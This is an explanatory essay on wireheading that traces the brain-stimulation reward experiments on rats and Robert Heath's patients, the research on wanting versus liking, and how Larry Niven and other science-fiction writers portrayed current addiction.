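# Human Wireheading: From Brain-Stimulation Experiments to Science Fiction and Ethics

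## What did the rat experiments show?

Wireheading is the direct electrical stimulation of the brain to produce pleasure without the activities that normally cause it, such as eating or sex. A wirehead is a person who does this habitually. The idea grew out of experiments on rats in the 1950s and on psychiatric patients, and its best-known version appears in Larry Niven's science fiction. Philosophers and futurists have since argued over whether a life of pleasure delivered by technology would be good. Much of this draws on a popular story that a rat with a wire in its brain will press a lever for current until it dies.

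The wire is an electrode, a thin metal lead insulated except at the tip, so that current reaches only a small patch of tissue. In a self-stimulation experiment, the animal triggers the current, usually by pressing a lever. If it then presses more often, the current is reinforcing, which means only that it makes the behaviour before it more frequent, whether or not it feels good. The most famous early electrodes sat in the septal area, a region deep in the front of the brain.

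### The discovery at McGill

James Olds came to McGill University in Montreal in 1953 with a doctorate in psychology and little experience working with brains. Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, taught him how to implant electrodes. They aimed for the reticular system of the midbrain, which researchers then linked to sleep and waking. A group at Yale had just found nearby brain sites where animals avoided stimulation. Olds more or less expected the same result, according to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a 1960s review from his later laboratory at the University of Michigan.

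The rat moved freely about a large box with corners labelled A to D, trailing a light wire, and Olds gave it a short burst of current whenever it entered corner A. It kept going back there. In Olds's account, which Thompson (1999) reprints in *James Olds*, the experimenters first attributed this to curiosity. On the second day they gave the rat current for each step towards corner B, and it got there within five minutes. After that they could steer it almost anywhere in the box. They then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash at both ends and current available halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to the halfway point and stopped there every time instead of going on to the food.

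The electrode had missed its target. An X-ray of the skull showed the tip well forward of the midbrain, but the rat died and the experimenters could not recover its brain, so the exact site remains uncertain. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the discovery to "a happy convergence of ineptitude and insight". The effect was hard to repeat. In a later article, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds recalled that some rats with electrodes at or near the original point seemed to favour the current, while others reacted as if it were unpleasant.

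The laboratory had no Skinner box, a small enclosure in which an animal presses a lever for a reward, so Milner built one to measure the effect. The first rat in the box took two to five minutes to learn and then stimulated itself about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep. A single shock from the experimenter started it pressing again.

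Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported on 15 rats with electrodes at a range of sites. Each rat had three hours with the current on and half an hour with it off, over two days. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the experimenters divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed a lever at least once. Rats with septal electrodes responded in 75 to 92 percent of the intervals with the current on and in 6 to 21 percent with it off. The measure is coarse, since a rat that pressed once every half-minute would score 100 percent, but the drop when the current stopped is clear. Olds and Milner called the current's control over behaviour "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" in animal experiments. At many other sites the current made no difference,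 and at some the rats did everything they could to avoid it.

### How strong was the effect?

Four years later, Olds (1958) reviewed the research, by then a large programme, in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. One early experiment sampled the middle and front of the rat brain with 76 electrodes placed more or less at random. Rats sought stimulation at 36 points, avoided it at 11 and were indifferent at the other 29.

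Rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour even when it did nothing, because it sat in front of the box's only opening and they stepped on it to look out. So Olds counted a site as rewarding only when the rate reached 200 presses an hour. Many sites far exceeded that rate. The highest rates, up to 7,000 an hour, came from the midbrain. Electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus, a structure at the base of the brain that helps regulate eating, drinking and sexual behaviour, often produced about 5,000. Sites further forward produced between about 200 and 3,000.

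The result was hard to reconcile with the leading theory of reward, which held that animals learn only when a discomfort, such as hunger or pain, decreases. The rats were working to increase excitation in their own brains. Sceptics suggested that any agitated animal might press a large pedal in a small box by accident, or that each shock might leave something like an itch that the next one relieved.

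Olds used a maze to test whether rats sought brain stimulation only because of a lingering effect of the previous shock. Two groups of rats, all 24 hours without food, ran the same maze, one for food and the other for stimulation. The stimulation group learned almost as fast as the food group and by the end ran just as fast. Its first run of each day took over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. The previous shock was by then a day old, so a lingering effect could hardly explain the improvement.

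In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross a grid that shocked its feet to earn three more stimulations at the opposite lever. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful shocks for stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food tolerated for food. In 1958 Olds estimated that the current motivated some rats at least twice as strongly as a day without food did. The later article puts the tolerated shock at four times what a hungry rat accepts for food.

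The current's effect also seemed to be linked to ordinary appetites. At some sites hunger raised the pressing rate, and at others male hormones did. One castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus, a structure in the forebrain, pressed readily for 15 microamperes when its testosterone was high but would not press even for 55 when the hormone was low.

Other species showed the effect too. Bursten and Delgado (1958), in *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey*, reported it in monkeys, and *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* reports it in cats and a bottle-nosed dolphin.

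Whether a rat became satiated depended on where its electrode was. Olds gave rats the lever for 48 hours. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then woke and resumed at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for one hour a day, and still only 1,000 times when it had the lever for 24 hours. Olds took this to be genuine satiation.

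The tireless rat of popular accounts had electrodes in the hypothalamus, while the rats that made the 1954 study famous had them in the septal area. Retellings tend to merge the two. A teaching page from ENS Lyon, for instance, puts the electrode in the septal area and then describes a rat that stimulates itself without stopping, even to eat.

### Do rats press until they die?

The claim that rats stopped eating does have a source. Olds described an experiment in which rats could get food for only 45 minutes a day, just long enough to eat what they needed to stay healthy. When the same box also had a stimulation pedal, they ate almost nothing, and Olds thought they would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in. In 1965 Spies, and separately Routtenberg and Lindy, reported similar self-starvation.

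*The self-deprivation phenomenon* (Rossi and Stutz, 1978) gives the clearest view of how this happens. The researchers gave 16 rats access to water only during a daily 30-minute session, when the rats could press a lever for it. Then, for four days, pressing a second lever on the opposite wall delivered brain stimulation. After a two-week recovery, the researchers repeated the test with food, which was also available only during the session. Eight rats almost totally neglected both water and food, while the other eight kept drinking and eating at a steady rate.

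One explanation was that the current removes hunger, as if the rat had eaten. To test this, Rossi and Stutz taped the timing of every shock each rat gave itself, then replayed that pattern to the same rat while only the food or water lever worked. The rats pressed for food and water as much as before, so the current had not removed their appetite. They had passed over food because a strong and immediate reward was competing with it in the same half-hour.

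The electrode site mattered here too. Seven of the eight self-deprivers had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the side of the hypothalamus, and the eighth had one in an area where those fibres converge. None of the rats that kept eating, including all three with septal electrodes, had an electrode in the bundle. But the self-deprivers had also pressed faster for stimulation before they had to choose between it and food, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the electrode site from that of the strength of the reward.

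The feeding schedule explains much of these results. When a rat can eat for only 30 or 45 minutes a day, every minute it spends at the stimulation lever shortens its only meal, and it feels the effects hours later, when it can no longer eat. A rat with constant access to food would give up much less by pressing, because it could press for an hour and eat afterwards, and even the rat that pressed for 26 hours stopped to sleep.

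More recent work also provides limited evidence against the legend. A 2015 study, *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, ran current continuously through the medial forebrain bundle on both sides of rats' brains for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, levelled off within one to three weeks and then gained weight with the current still on. The paper presents this as an unambiguous refutation of the belief that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. But these rats received the current without pressing a lever, so they never had to give up stimulation to reach their food. The study shows that the stimulation itself does not make rats waste away, which is consistent with Rossi and Stutz's playback test. It does not show what rats do when they must choose between stimulation and food.

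In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) gave five mildly underfed rats with electrodes in the same fibre bundle a choice between half a second of stimulation and one or two sugar pellets. Depending on the size of the two rewards, the rats either preferred the sugar or showed no preference. The set-up differed from the starvation studies in ways that probably matter. A five-second pause followed each choice, so no rat could press in rapid succession. The experimenters also used the lowest current that sustained brisk pressing, whereas Rossi and Stutz had tuned theirs for the fastest pressing they could get. Finally, the rats received the rest of their day's food after the session.

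The experiments support a narrower version of the popular claim. When a strong current is applied at certain sites and rats have less than an hour a day to eat, some will neglect food to the point where they would die if nobody intervened.

### From pressing to pleasure

The 1954 paper had "positive reinforcement" in its title, but Olds called his 1956 *Scientific American* article on the work *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*. The change from "reinforcement" to "pleasure" was easy to make because, as Norgren notes, psychologists then treated reinforcement as another word for reward, and reward meant pleasure. Olds wrote, with some humour, that the first rat had stayed in its corner with "an excited and happy look".

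The inference has some support. Rats learned mazes and crossed painful grids for the current, much as people work for things they enjoy. The links to hunger and sex hormones suggest that the electrode reaches circuits also involved in ordinary pleasures. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found nerve cells in monkeys that responded to food when the animal was hungry but not when it was full. These cells were in a region where monkeys would also stimulate themselves.

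Yet all of this is evidence about what animals will work for. Rolls and colleagues define reward as anything an animal will work for, so calling the current "rewarding" in their sense doesn't tell us how it feels. An animal might press because the current creates an urge to press again, with little or no enjoyment when the current comes. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held a similar view. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022), he thought that self-stimulation excites a system for eager anticipation and pursuit, and that enjoying the thing pursued depends on different circuitry. Later research has drawn much the same distinction between wanting, the urge to get a reward, and liking, the pleasure of having it.

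Some rats behaved in ways that would not be expected if the stimulation were simply pleasant. In a 1959 experiment by Stein and Ray, summarised in *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1*, each press on one lever delivered a pulse and raised the current slightly, while each press on the other delivered the same pulse and lowered it. Two rats, tested for four and six hours, switched between the levers and kept the current within fairly narrow bounds, although they could have driven it ever higher. Warren Roberts found that at some sites a rat would work to turn the current on and then work quickly to turn it off. He also found rats that pressed very fast while confined to the box but escaped as soon as they found a way out, even though their press counts alone would have suggested that the stimulation was pleasant.

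## Did people with electrodes in their brains feel pleasure?

Unlike rats, people can describe what the current feels like. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist and neurologist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began placing electrodes deep in patients' brains in 1950, three years before Olds arrived at McGill. Some of his patients later pressed buttons to receive current, much as the rats pressed levers, and Heath reported that they felt pleasure. Researchers still disagree about whether he was right, partly because most of the descriptions are in his words rather than the patients'.

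### Heath's programme at Tulane

*The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) reports that the programme ran for three decades and involved about 100 patients. The first patients had schizophrenia, and later ones had various other conditions. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* reports that most of the patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. Heath and his co-workers drilled through the skull, guided electrodes to chosen sites and left them there, at first for a few days and later for years.

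Heath came to the method through lobotomy, in which surgeons removed or disconnected part of the front of the brain. As the main psychiatrist evaluating a study of such operations, he found that they blunted patients' emotions without relieving their symptoms. His biographer, the science writer Lone Frank, tells this story in the History News Network interview *Was a Tulane Psychiatrist Described by Some as a Monster a Victim of Presentism?* Heath wanted to correct faulty brain activity without destroying tissue. He mainly hoped to treat schizophrenia, which he considered a biological disease at a time when Freudians led American psychiatry. He thought that people with schizophrenia could not feel pleasure, a condition called anhedonia, and he hoped to evoke pleasure by applying electric current to the deep emotional areas of the brain.

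Some patients did respond. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, the physiologist José Delgado, who also worked with implanted electrodes, summarised results from 23 people with schizophrenia. Septal stimulation made them more alert, and sometimes more talkative, euphoric or pleased. According to HedWeb's *The Orgasmic Brain*, Heath said it stopped rage attacks in violent patients and relieved the pain of cancer and arthritis. But the benefits often faded. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes patients, nearly catatonic with despair, who smiled and even giggled while the current was on, but whose symptoms returned when it stopped. Heath's team had little experience implanting electrodes, and *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* mentions early infections and seizures.

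Heath had seen brain stimulation produce pleasant effects in people before Olds and Milner saw their rat return to its corner. In *Serendipity and the cerebral localization of pleasure*, Baumeister (2006) argues that Heath failed to recognise what he had found, at least partly because of his theory of what caused schizophrenia. Presumably, when a patient brightened up, he took it as evidence about that disease rather than about brains in general.

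Heath's "septal region" included several structures besides the septal nuclei, among them part of the ventral striatum, according to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*. The ventral striatum contains the nucleus accumbens, which plays a large part in motivation. Two patients with "septal" electrodes might therefore have received current in quite different tissue.

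### The self-stimulation studies of 1963

In *Intracranial Self-Stimulation in Man*, published in *Science* in April 1963, Bishop, Elder and Heath applied the method used on rats to a person, to test whether his behaviour would follow the current as predictably as an animal's had. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014) describe the experiment in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*. The subject was a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures, including the septal area, the amygdala and the head of the caudate nucleus. The researchers had labelled each electrode "rewarding" or "aversive". The man could send current to an electrode by operating a lever or a button. During the experiment, the researchers changed which electrodes these controlled and adjusted the current.

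Heath published a second study that year, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), on two patients, this time with their own accounts of the stimulation. Although he was the researcher with the most interest in finding pleasure, he concluded that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". This finding is important for everything that came later because it means that a count of button presses cannot establish that a person is enjoying the current.

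Delgado's book describes what appear to be the same two patients, one with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleep, and the other with epilepsy. The man with narcolepsy carried a small stimulator with buttons for several brain sites. He said the septal button made him feel "good", but the stimulation also left him impatient and anxious, possibly because the current aroused people sexually without satisfying them. In 1964 Heath reported some degree of sexual arousal in 54 patients during septal stimulation, and none of them reached orgasm from it.

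### Patient B-19

Heath's best-known patient is a man he called B-19, whom he described in two 1972 papers. B-19 was 24 and gay, and had epilepsy, a history of drug use and long-standing suicidal depression. Heath implanted electrodes at several sites in his brain and, for limited periods, let him stimulate those sites himself with a push-button device.

On three occasions, B-19 stimulated his septal area 900, 1,200 and 1,500 times. He reached the highest count in a three-hour session, at an average of 500 presses an hour. That is near the low end of the range for Olds's rats with electrodes towards the front of the brain, and far below the rate for rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus. Still, B-19 protested each time the researchers took the device away. Heath wrote that B-19 reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth (good will)", along with sexual arousal and a compulsion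 to masturbate.

Heath then tried to use these effects to change B-19's sexual orientation by pairing the pleasure of the current with heterosexual activity until the activity became pleasant in itself. B-19 watched a heterosexual pornographic film and became aroused. Later Heath arranged for a 21-year-old prostitute to have sex with B-19 in a hospital room, with current to his septal area and wires recording his brain activity. Heath called the result a success and said B-19 later had a ten-month affair with a married woman. Scientific American reports that a later review of Heath's work casts doubt on his claim that B-19 remained heterosexual.

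Even if B-19 did have the affair, it would not show that the current changed his orientation. He was one man, with no comparison patient, and he knew what his doctors hoped would happen. In his 1973 book *Brain Control* and in later remarks, the neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein criticized Heath's work more broadly, saying that Heath ran too few controls and read what he wanted into the data.

The objections about consent are at least as serious. B-19 agreed to take part while in police custody for possessing marijuana, when it would have been hard to refuse a doctor. The researchers called the 35-year-old man "clearly nonnormal" but, as Koivuniemi and Otto note, never said that he consented or understood the purpose of the experiment. Koivuniemi and Otto count this experiment as a clear example of mind control, which they define as intentionally changing someone's behaviour through brain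 stimulation without that person's consent.

Heath has defenders. *In Review*, a review of Frank's biography in AANS Neurosurgeon, calls him "an incredible pioneer" who began before the first psychiatric drugs were available. Frank says that B-19 was unhappy with his sexuality, wanted to be heterosexual and asked to try sex with a woman. Heath cleared the plan with the district attorney. In 1968, American psychiatry still listed homosexuality as a disorder, and other doctors were giving gay men electric shocks to the testicles. Former colleagues told Frank that Heath was a humane clinician who had pushed for single rooms in place of crowded wards, though several also said he was not a very good scientist. Frank asks readers to judge him by the standards of his time, but she agrees with people who now call his work terribly unethical.

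The colleagues' judgement matters more than the praise in deciding whether the patients felt pleasure, because even a kind doctor can misread a patient. Heath had also believed since 1950 that stimulating this part of the brain would give his patients the pleasure they lacked.

### Wanting and liking

B-19 may instead have kept pressing because he wanted the current without much liking it. *Affective neuroscience of pleasure* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2008) divides reward into wanting, liking and learning, and argues that partly separate brain systems produce them. Wanting and liking usually occur together, so the evidence that they are separate comes from experiments that change one without changing the other.

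To measure liking without relying on how hard an animal will work, researchers use facial expressions. Newborn babies, apes and rats all lick their lips at a sweet taste, and rats gape and shake their heads at a bitter one. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) reviews what happens to these reactions when researchers alter the brain.

Many scientists once thought that dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal one another, produced pleasure. In one experiment, researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine cells in rats' reward pathways, leaving about 1 percent of the normal dopamine level. The rats still reacted to sugar as if they liked it just as much. People with Parkinson's disease, who also lose much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sweet tastes. Raising dopamine makes rats work harder for sugar but doesn't make them like it more, as judged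 by how much they lick their lips.

Other chemicals do change liking. When researchers inject an opioid drug into a spot of about one cubic millimetre in a rat's nucleus accumbens, the rat shows at least twice as many liking reactions to sugar. Injecting the drug further back in the accumbens roughly halves those reactions. Both injections increase the rat's urge to eat by the same amount, so a rat can want food more while liking it less.

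In 1991, Kent Berridge and Valenstein, Heath's critic, ran the test closest to Olds's work. They stimulated rats in the lateral hypothalamus, a classic site for self-stimulation, which made them eat at least four times as much as usual. If the rats were eating more because the food tasted better, they should also have licked their lips more. They did not, and some gaped and shook their heads at pure sugar as though it were bitter.

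Berridge and Kringelbach point out that this experiment showed only that the current did not make sugar more pleasant. The current might still have produced a pleasure of its own that had nothing to do with taste. They could not settle that with rats, so they went back to the human patients.

### Did B-19 like the current or only want it?

Berridge and Kringelbach think that most so-called pleasure electrodes produced wanting with little or no liking. Their main human example is B-19. They point out that Heath never reported him saying that the stimulation felt pleasurable or nice. The stimulation made B-19 want sex more, and want more stimulation, but it never took the place of sex. They call such a state "sham reward", because an onlooker, and perhaps even the person, could mistake a strong urge for enjoyment. The BBC's *The science of addiction* adds that Heath wondered at the time whether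 B-19 was simply bad at expressing his feelings.

Kesner, Calva and Ikemoto (2022) reach a similar view from animal research in *Seeking motivation and reward*. Stimulation that animals will work to receive also makes them move forward, sniff, explore and try harder for other rewards. Kesner and colleagues conclude that the stimulation activates a drive to seek, which is reinforcing in itself.

But there are more reports of pleasure than Berridge and Kringelbach's account of B-19 suggests. The second 1972 paper on this patient, Moan and Heath's *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, describes "subjectively reported and behaviorally observed states of pleasure", as well as euphoria, relaxation and confidence. This contradicts the claim that nobody described him as showing signs of pleasure. Relaxation would also be odd in someone who felt only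 an urge. In Delgado's retelling, the man with narcolepsy used the word "good" himself.

But "pleasure" in the B-19 papers is the summary of experimenters who expected to find it, which is why Valenstein's complaint about missing controls matters. In a convincing test, patients would have rated their pleasure and their urge to press separately, without knowing whether the current was on. Heath's films might help a little by showing whether patients' faces changed with the current. Tulane has largely restricted access to them, though Frank eventually got to watch some.

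The sham reward idea also has a difficulty, because eager anticipation can feel good. If B-19 felt warm, alert and excited and called this pleasure, he was not obviously mistaken, even if the current acted mainly on circuits for wanting. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that some electrodes may cause real pleasure and say only that most published cases do not look very pleasant to them.

### A woman who could not leave the dial alone

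The closest medical case to a wirehead is a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensations. Her doctors implanted it to treat chronic pain, and she controlled the strength of the current with a dial. Portenoy and colleagues (1986) reported in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* that the current also gave her erotic sensations and that she came to use it compulsively.

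At the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family, according to the case report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. Several times she begged for someone to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back. In the two years before the report, her compulsive use came with frequent attacks of anxiety, a feeling of being detached from herself, periods of drinking too much fluid, and almost complete inactivity.

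The erotic sensations suggest that she enjoyed the current, at least at first. But she also pleaded to have the device taken away, as some people with addictions ask others to hide their drugs, which is consistent with her urge to use it having become stronger than her enjoyment. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case establishes "the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation". A single case can show that such addiction is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether a healthy person with the same electrode would become addicted.

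### What later patients reported

Deep brain stimulation, in which doctors treat an illness with current from implanted electrodes, has since become an established therapy for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Doctors have also tried it for psychiatric conditions, placing electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, in or near the tissue that Heath stimulated. These later patients' reports are useful evidence because their doctors were not trying to produce pleasure.

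In a 2008 study of accumbens stimulation for depression, which Berridge and Kringelbach describe, patients usually could not tell whether the current was on. The researchers saw no sign of liking and noted the contrast with Heath's findings. Some patients instead felt a sudden wish to do something. When the current came on, one man said he noticed no change, but then remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen its famous cathedral and planned to go. He went the day after the operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, a favourite pastime from 12 years earlier.

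Stimulating other sites has produced livelier reactions. In a 2003 case, a woman had an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease. She acted as if she were in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people, then went on clothes-buying binges. As the stimulation continued, she grew tense and hostile and came to believe that her sons were plotting to take her money.

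Stimulating a reward area can even weaken a craving. Koivuniemi and Otto describe a man who received electrodes in his nucleus accumbens for an anxiety disorder. His anxiety did not improve, but his alcohol dependence improved markedly, and his doctors proposed stimulating the site as a possible treatment for addiction. *Innovative perspectives in limbic surgery using deep brain stimulation*, a 2023 review, still lists the nucleus accumbens among the surgical targets for addiction.

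Patients also report relief. Morten Kringelbach has seen people with chronic pain improve dramatically when doctors switch on electrodes in other parts of the brain. He and Berridge suspect that brain stimulation improves mood partly by easing pain, anxiety or depression. Many of Heath's patients were psychotic, suicidal or in pain, so some of the pleasure he saw may also have been relief.

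## How did science fiction create the wirehead?

The image of the wirehead who starves while smiling comes from fiction, mostly from the American writer Larry Niven. Niven published his first story in 1964 and set much of his work in Known Space, a shared future in which humans live on many worlds and deal with several alien species. In his stories, he explains wireheading by citing the rat experiments, in the version where the rats press the lever until they die. He may well have found this version in popular science writing. In a comment on SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review*, a reader who has talked with Niven about his stories says he usually takes an idea from a science magazine and builds a story on it. The comment is about organ transplants, another of Niven's themes, but wireheading fits the same pattern.

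### A death in Los Angeles

The magazine *Galaxy* printed "The Organleggers" in January 1969, and later reprints use the title "Death by Ecstasy". The story takes place in 2123, on an Earth of eighteen billion people. Its narrator, Gil Hamilton, is a detective in the United Nations police. A Los Angeles officer asks him to identify the body of Owen Jennison, who once mined asteroids with him for three years.

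AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* reproduces the scene in which Jennison, with a month's growth of beard, sits in an armchair in a tiny, windowless apartment. He is grinning only because he has starved until little more than dried skin covers his skull. A small black cylinder sticks out of the top of his head, and a cord runs from it to a wall socket.

Niven calls the cylinder a droud and defines it as "a current addict's transformer". A transformer changes voltage, so the droud presumably turns household current into something a brain can survive. After an operation to place a wire in the "pleasure center", the addict only has to plug in. A droud keeps running until someone disconnects it, whereas Olds's rats had to press a lever for current and got none while they slept.

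In Niven's future, people generally blame current addicts alone for their addiction because, as SFF Remembrance explains, nobody can have the operation without knowing that addiction will follow. This attitude makes the droud a good murder weapon. When the police find a man dead in his own locked apartment, still connected to a droud, they have every reason to think he chose to use it.

Hamilton doubts it because he knows his friend. Asteroid miners own little but guard their few souvenirs, and the apartment contains none. Jennison would have hated the place, and he never phoned Hamilton to say he was on Earth. The local detective suggests that perhaps Jennison "didn't notice his surroundings". This is plausible, since a man who cared only about the current might well lose his possessions, ignore his friends and live anywhere. Hamilton therefore has to argue from what Jennison was like before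 the wire. He turns out to be right, as someone had forced the addiction on Jennison and made sure he could not escape.

SFF Remembrance finds the mystery the least interesting part of the story, but the mystery's solution undermines the rule that addicts have chosen their fate. With the current on, a willing addict and a murder victim would look the same, and neither would try to get away. An observer could tell them apart only by knowing the history of the operation.

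### Pleasure at a distance

Niven's *Ringworld* (1970) introduces the tasp, a device that stimulates the pleasure centre of someone else's brain from a distance. The target needs no surgery or implant and may not know that anyone is aiming it at them.

On Niven's future Earth, some people use tasps on strangers who look miserable, giving them a sudden burst of joy for no apparent reason. The users think of this as making someone's day, but it is also a practical joke, since part of the fun is watching the strangers' faces from a hiding place. The strangers never agreed to it, and people in Known Space consider it a violation.

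The tasp becomes more sinister aboard the expedition's ship to the Ringworld, an enormous artificial ring around a star. Nessus, an alien from a species that regards cowardice as wisdom, has a tasp implanted in his body. He uses it on Speaker-to-Animals, a large and warlike alien of another species, when Speaker tries to take control of the ship. The tasp doesn't physically injure Speaker, but Nessus warns that frequent use would make him dependent on it, and therefore on Nessus. Speaker would have met a threat of pain with violence, but he backs down at this warning.

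The scene is closer than the droud to Olds's first experiment, because Nessus controls when Speaker is stimulated, just as the experimenter, not the rat, controlled the current. However, no existing device could target a small, deep region of a stranger's brain from a distance. Doctors can stimulate the brain through the skull with magnetic pulses, but they hold the coil against the head, and the effect weakens quickly with depth.

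### Louis Wu's timer

Louis Wu, the human hero of *Ringworld*, has become an addict himself by the start of *The Ringworld Engineers* (1979). The two novels are set in 2850 and 2873, according to EBSCO's *Ringworld and The Ringworld Engineers by Larry Niven*, and Louis is over 200 years old by the second. Unlike Jennison, he manages his habit. *FDA Considers Approving Droud?* (Akin, 2005) explains that the timer on Louis's droud is so complicated that he can't immediately switch the current back on when it stops, which gives him time to eat and look after himself.

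This is a more careful picture of addiction than the one in "Death by Ecstasy". Louis knows while the current is off that he will want too much of it, so he uses a timer to limit himself. The woman with the thalamic electrode had to rely on other people to limit her use, and they, unlike a timer, could be persuaded to give in.

The Hindmost, an alien of Nessus's species, kidnaps Louis for a second expedition and expects his need for the droud to keep him obedient, but Louis quits using it. In a passage quoted in Goodreads' *The Ringworld Engineers Quotes*, he is about to drop over a railing with a flying belt and wonders whether he had needed "the risk of his life to prove its value" all along, rather than the wire. Niven thus contrasts the thrill of pursuit with the pleasure of the wire. Panksepp would have found this contrast odd, since he thought that self-stimulation itself excites a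 system for eager pursuit.

Niven returned to the addiction in the first chapter of *Ringworld's Children* (2004). Louis recalls giving his droud to Speaker, now called Chmeee, who smashed it. Twelve or thirteen years after stranding the Hindmost's ship, Louis wakes from a long medical treatment and finds a replacement on a table. He takes it for bait and reaches for the socket at the back of his head. Then he laughs, because the machine that healed him has rebuilt his skull without one. The ship's computer starts to direct him to a source of current, but he interrupts to ask for breakfast.

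Louis has been off the wire for years, but he still reaches into his hair for the socket without thinking. He is the only addict in Niven's stories known to have recovered, so his recovery is weak evidence that others could.

### Does the wire select for self-control?

*The Ringworld Engineers* also describes how wireheading affects humanity over centuries. Niven calls it "the youngest of mankind's sins" and says most human cultures have at some time seen it as a major scourge, because users stop working and die of self-neglect. After some generations, though, these cultures come to see it as a mixed blessing, because the wire replaces alcohol and other drugs and its users tend not to have children. By Louis's time, people prone to addiction, whether to the wire or to any lesser habit, have been dying out in this way for about eight hundred years.

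This argument from natural selection works only if people differ in how easily they become addicted to the wire, the difference is partly inherited, and those who become addicted have fewer children as a result. Vulnerability to drug addiction is partly genetic, which makes the idea somewhat plausible. Timing also matters, because people who take up the wire after raising a family have already passed on their genes. In a society where people live for centuries, most users could fall into this group.

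A more serious difficulty is that, in Niven's account, almost everyone who gets the wire becomes an addict, so self-control after the operation would make little difference. Selection would mostly favour people who refuse the operation, perhaps because they are cautious, squeamish or content with their lives. These traits may overlap with self-control, but they are not the same. Louis also becomes addicted, even though he is unusually resourceful and lives after eight centuries of this selection.

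### Where the word came from

The idea of the human wirehead dates from 1969 or earlier. Writers often credit the word to Niven's 1969 story as well, which is plausible but unproven. Wordnik, an online dictionary, quotes an article that says Niven coined "wirehead" there, but the quotation includes no line from the story that contains the word, and the story's opening uses "current addict" instead. The word was in print by 1979 at the latest, when Niven used it for Louis on the first page of *The Ringworld Engineers*. Niven kept both terms, and in *Ringworld's Children* Louis thinks of himself as "the current addict, the wirehead."

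The word was later also applied to people without wires in their brains. The *wirehead* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of computer slang, defines the word as a hardware hacker or an expert in local networks, and gives the science-fiction term as the probable source. Bruce Sterling's Shaper/Mechanist stories use it for people who link their minds to machines.

### Two other versions

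In Michael Crichton's novel *The Terminal Man* (1972), surgeons implant forty electrodes in the brain of Harry Benson, a man whose seizures make him violent. A small computer detects the start of a seizure and sends current to stop it. Because some of the current produces pleasure, Benson's brain learns to start seizures more often, without his ever deciding to seek the pleasure.

Crichton's premise is strict reinforcement, with a seizure in place of the lever press. Benson doesn't have to want the current, or even know that his seizures trigger it. A real brain may not be able to learn to produce seizures this way, but Crichton saw that a reward can change a person's behaviour without the person choosing to change.

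Spider Robinson's short story "God Is an Iron" (1979) starts from nearly the same scene as "Death by Ecstasy". A burglar breaks into an apartment and finds a woman plugged into the wall and close to death. He disconnects her and nurses her back to health, so she can explain herself, unlike Hamilton's friend, whom Hamilton reaches too late. She did choose the wire, as a pleasant way to die after a life with very little pleasure. Robinson is more interested in why someone would want the current so badly than in what it does.

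He later built the story into the novel *Mindkiller* (1982). Wordnik gives its tagline as "Pleasure — it's the only way to die". The novel's antagonist, Jacques, can enslave people by producing ecstasy in their brains from a distance, much as Nessus does with the tasp.

### What did the fiction add to the experiments?

In Niven's stories, anyone who plugs in a droud feels pure joy. The experiments do not support this. Rats ignored or avoided the current at many sites, and patients' reports ranged from good feelings mixed with anxiety to noticing nothing at all. Niven also assumes that a person who can't stop must be enjoying it, an inference Berridge and Kringelbach reject.

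There is slightly more evidence for near-universal addiction. Some rats and at least one patient did become compulsive, but half of Rossi and Stutz's rats kept eating, and Olds's rat with a septal electrode stopped once it was satisfied. Nobody has given a group of healthy people unlimited access to a well-placed electrode, so the rate of addiction is unknown and Niven's figure of nearly everyone is a guess.

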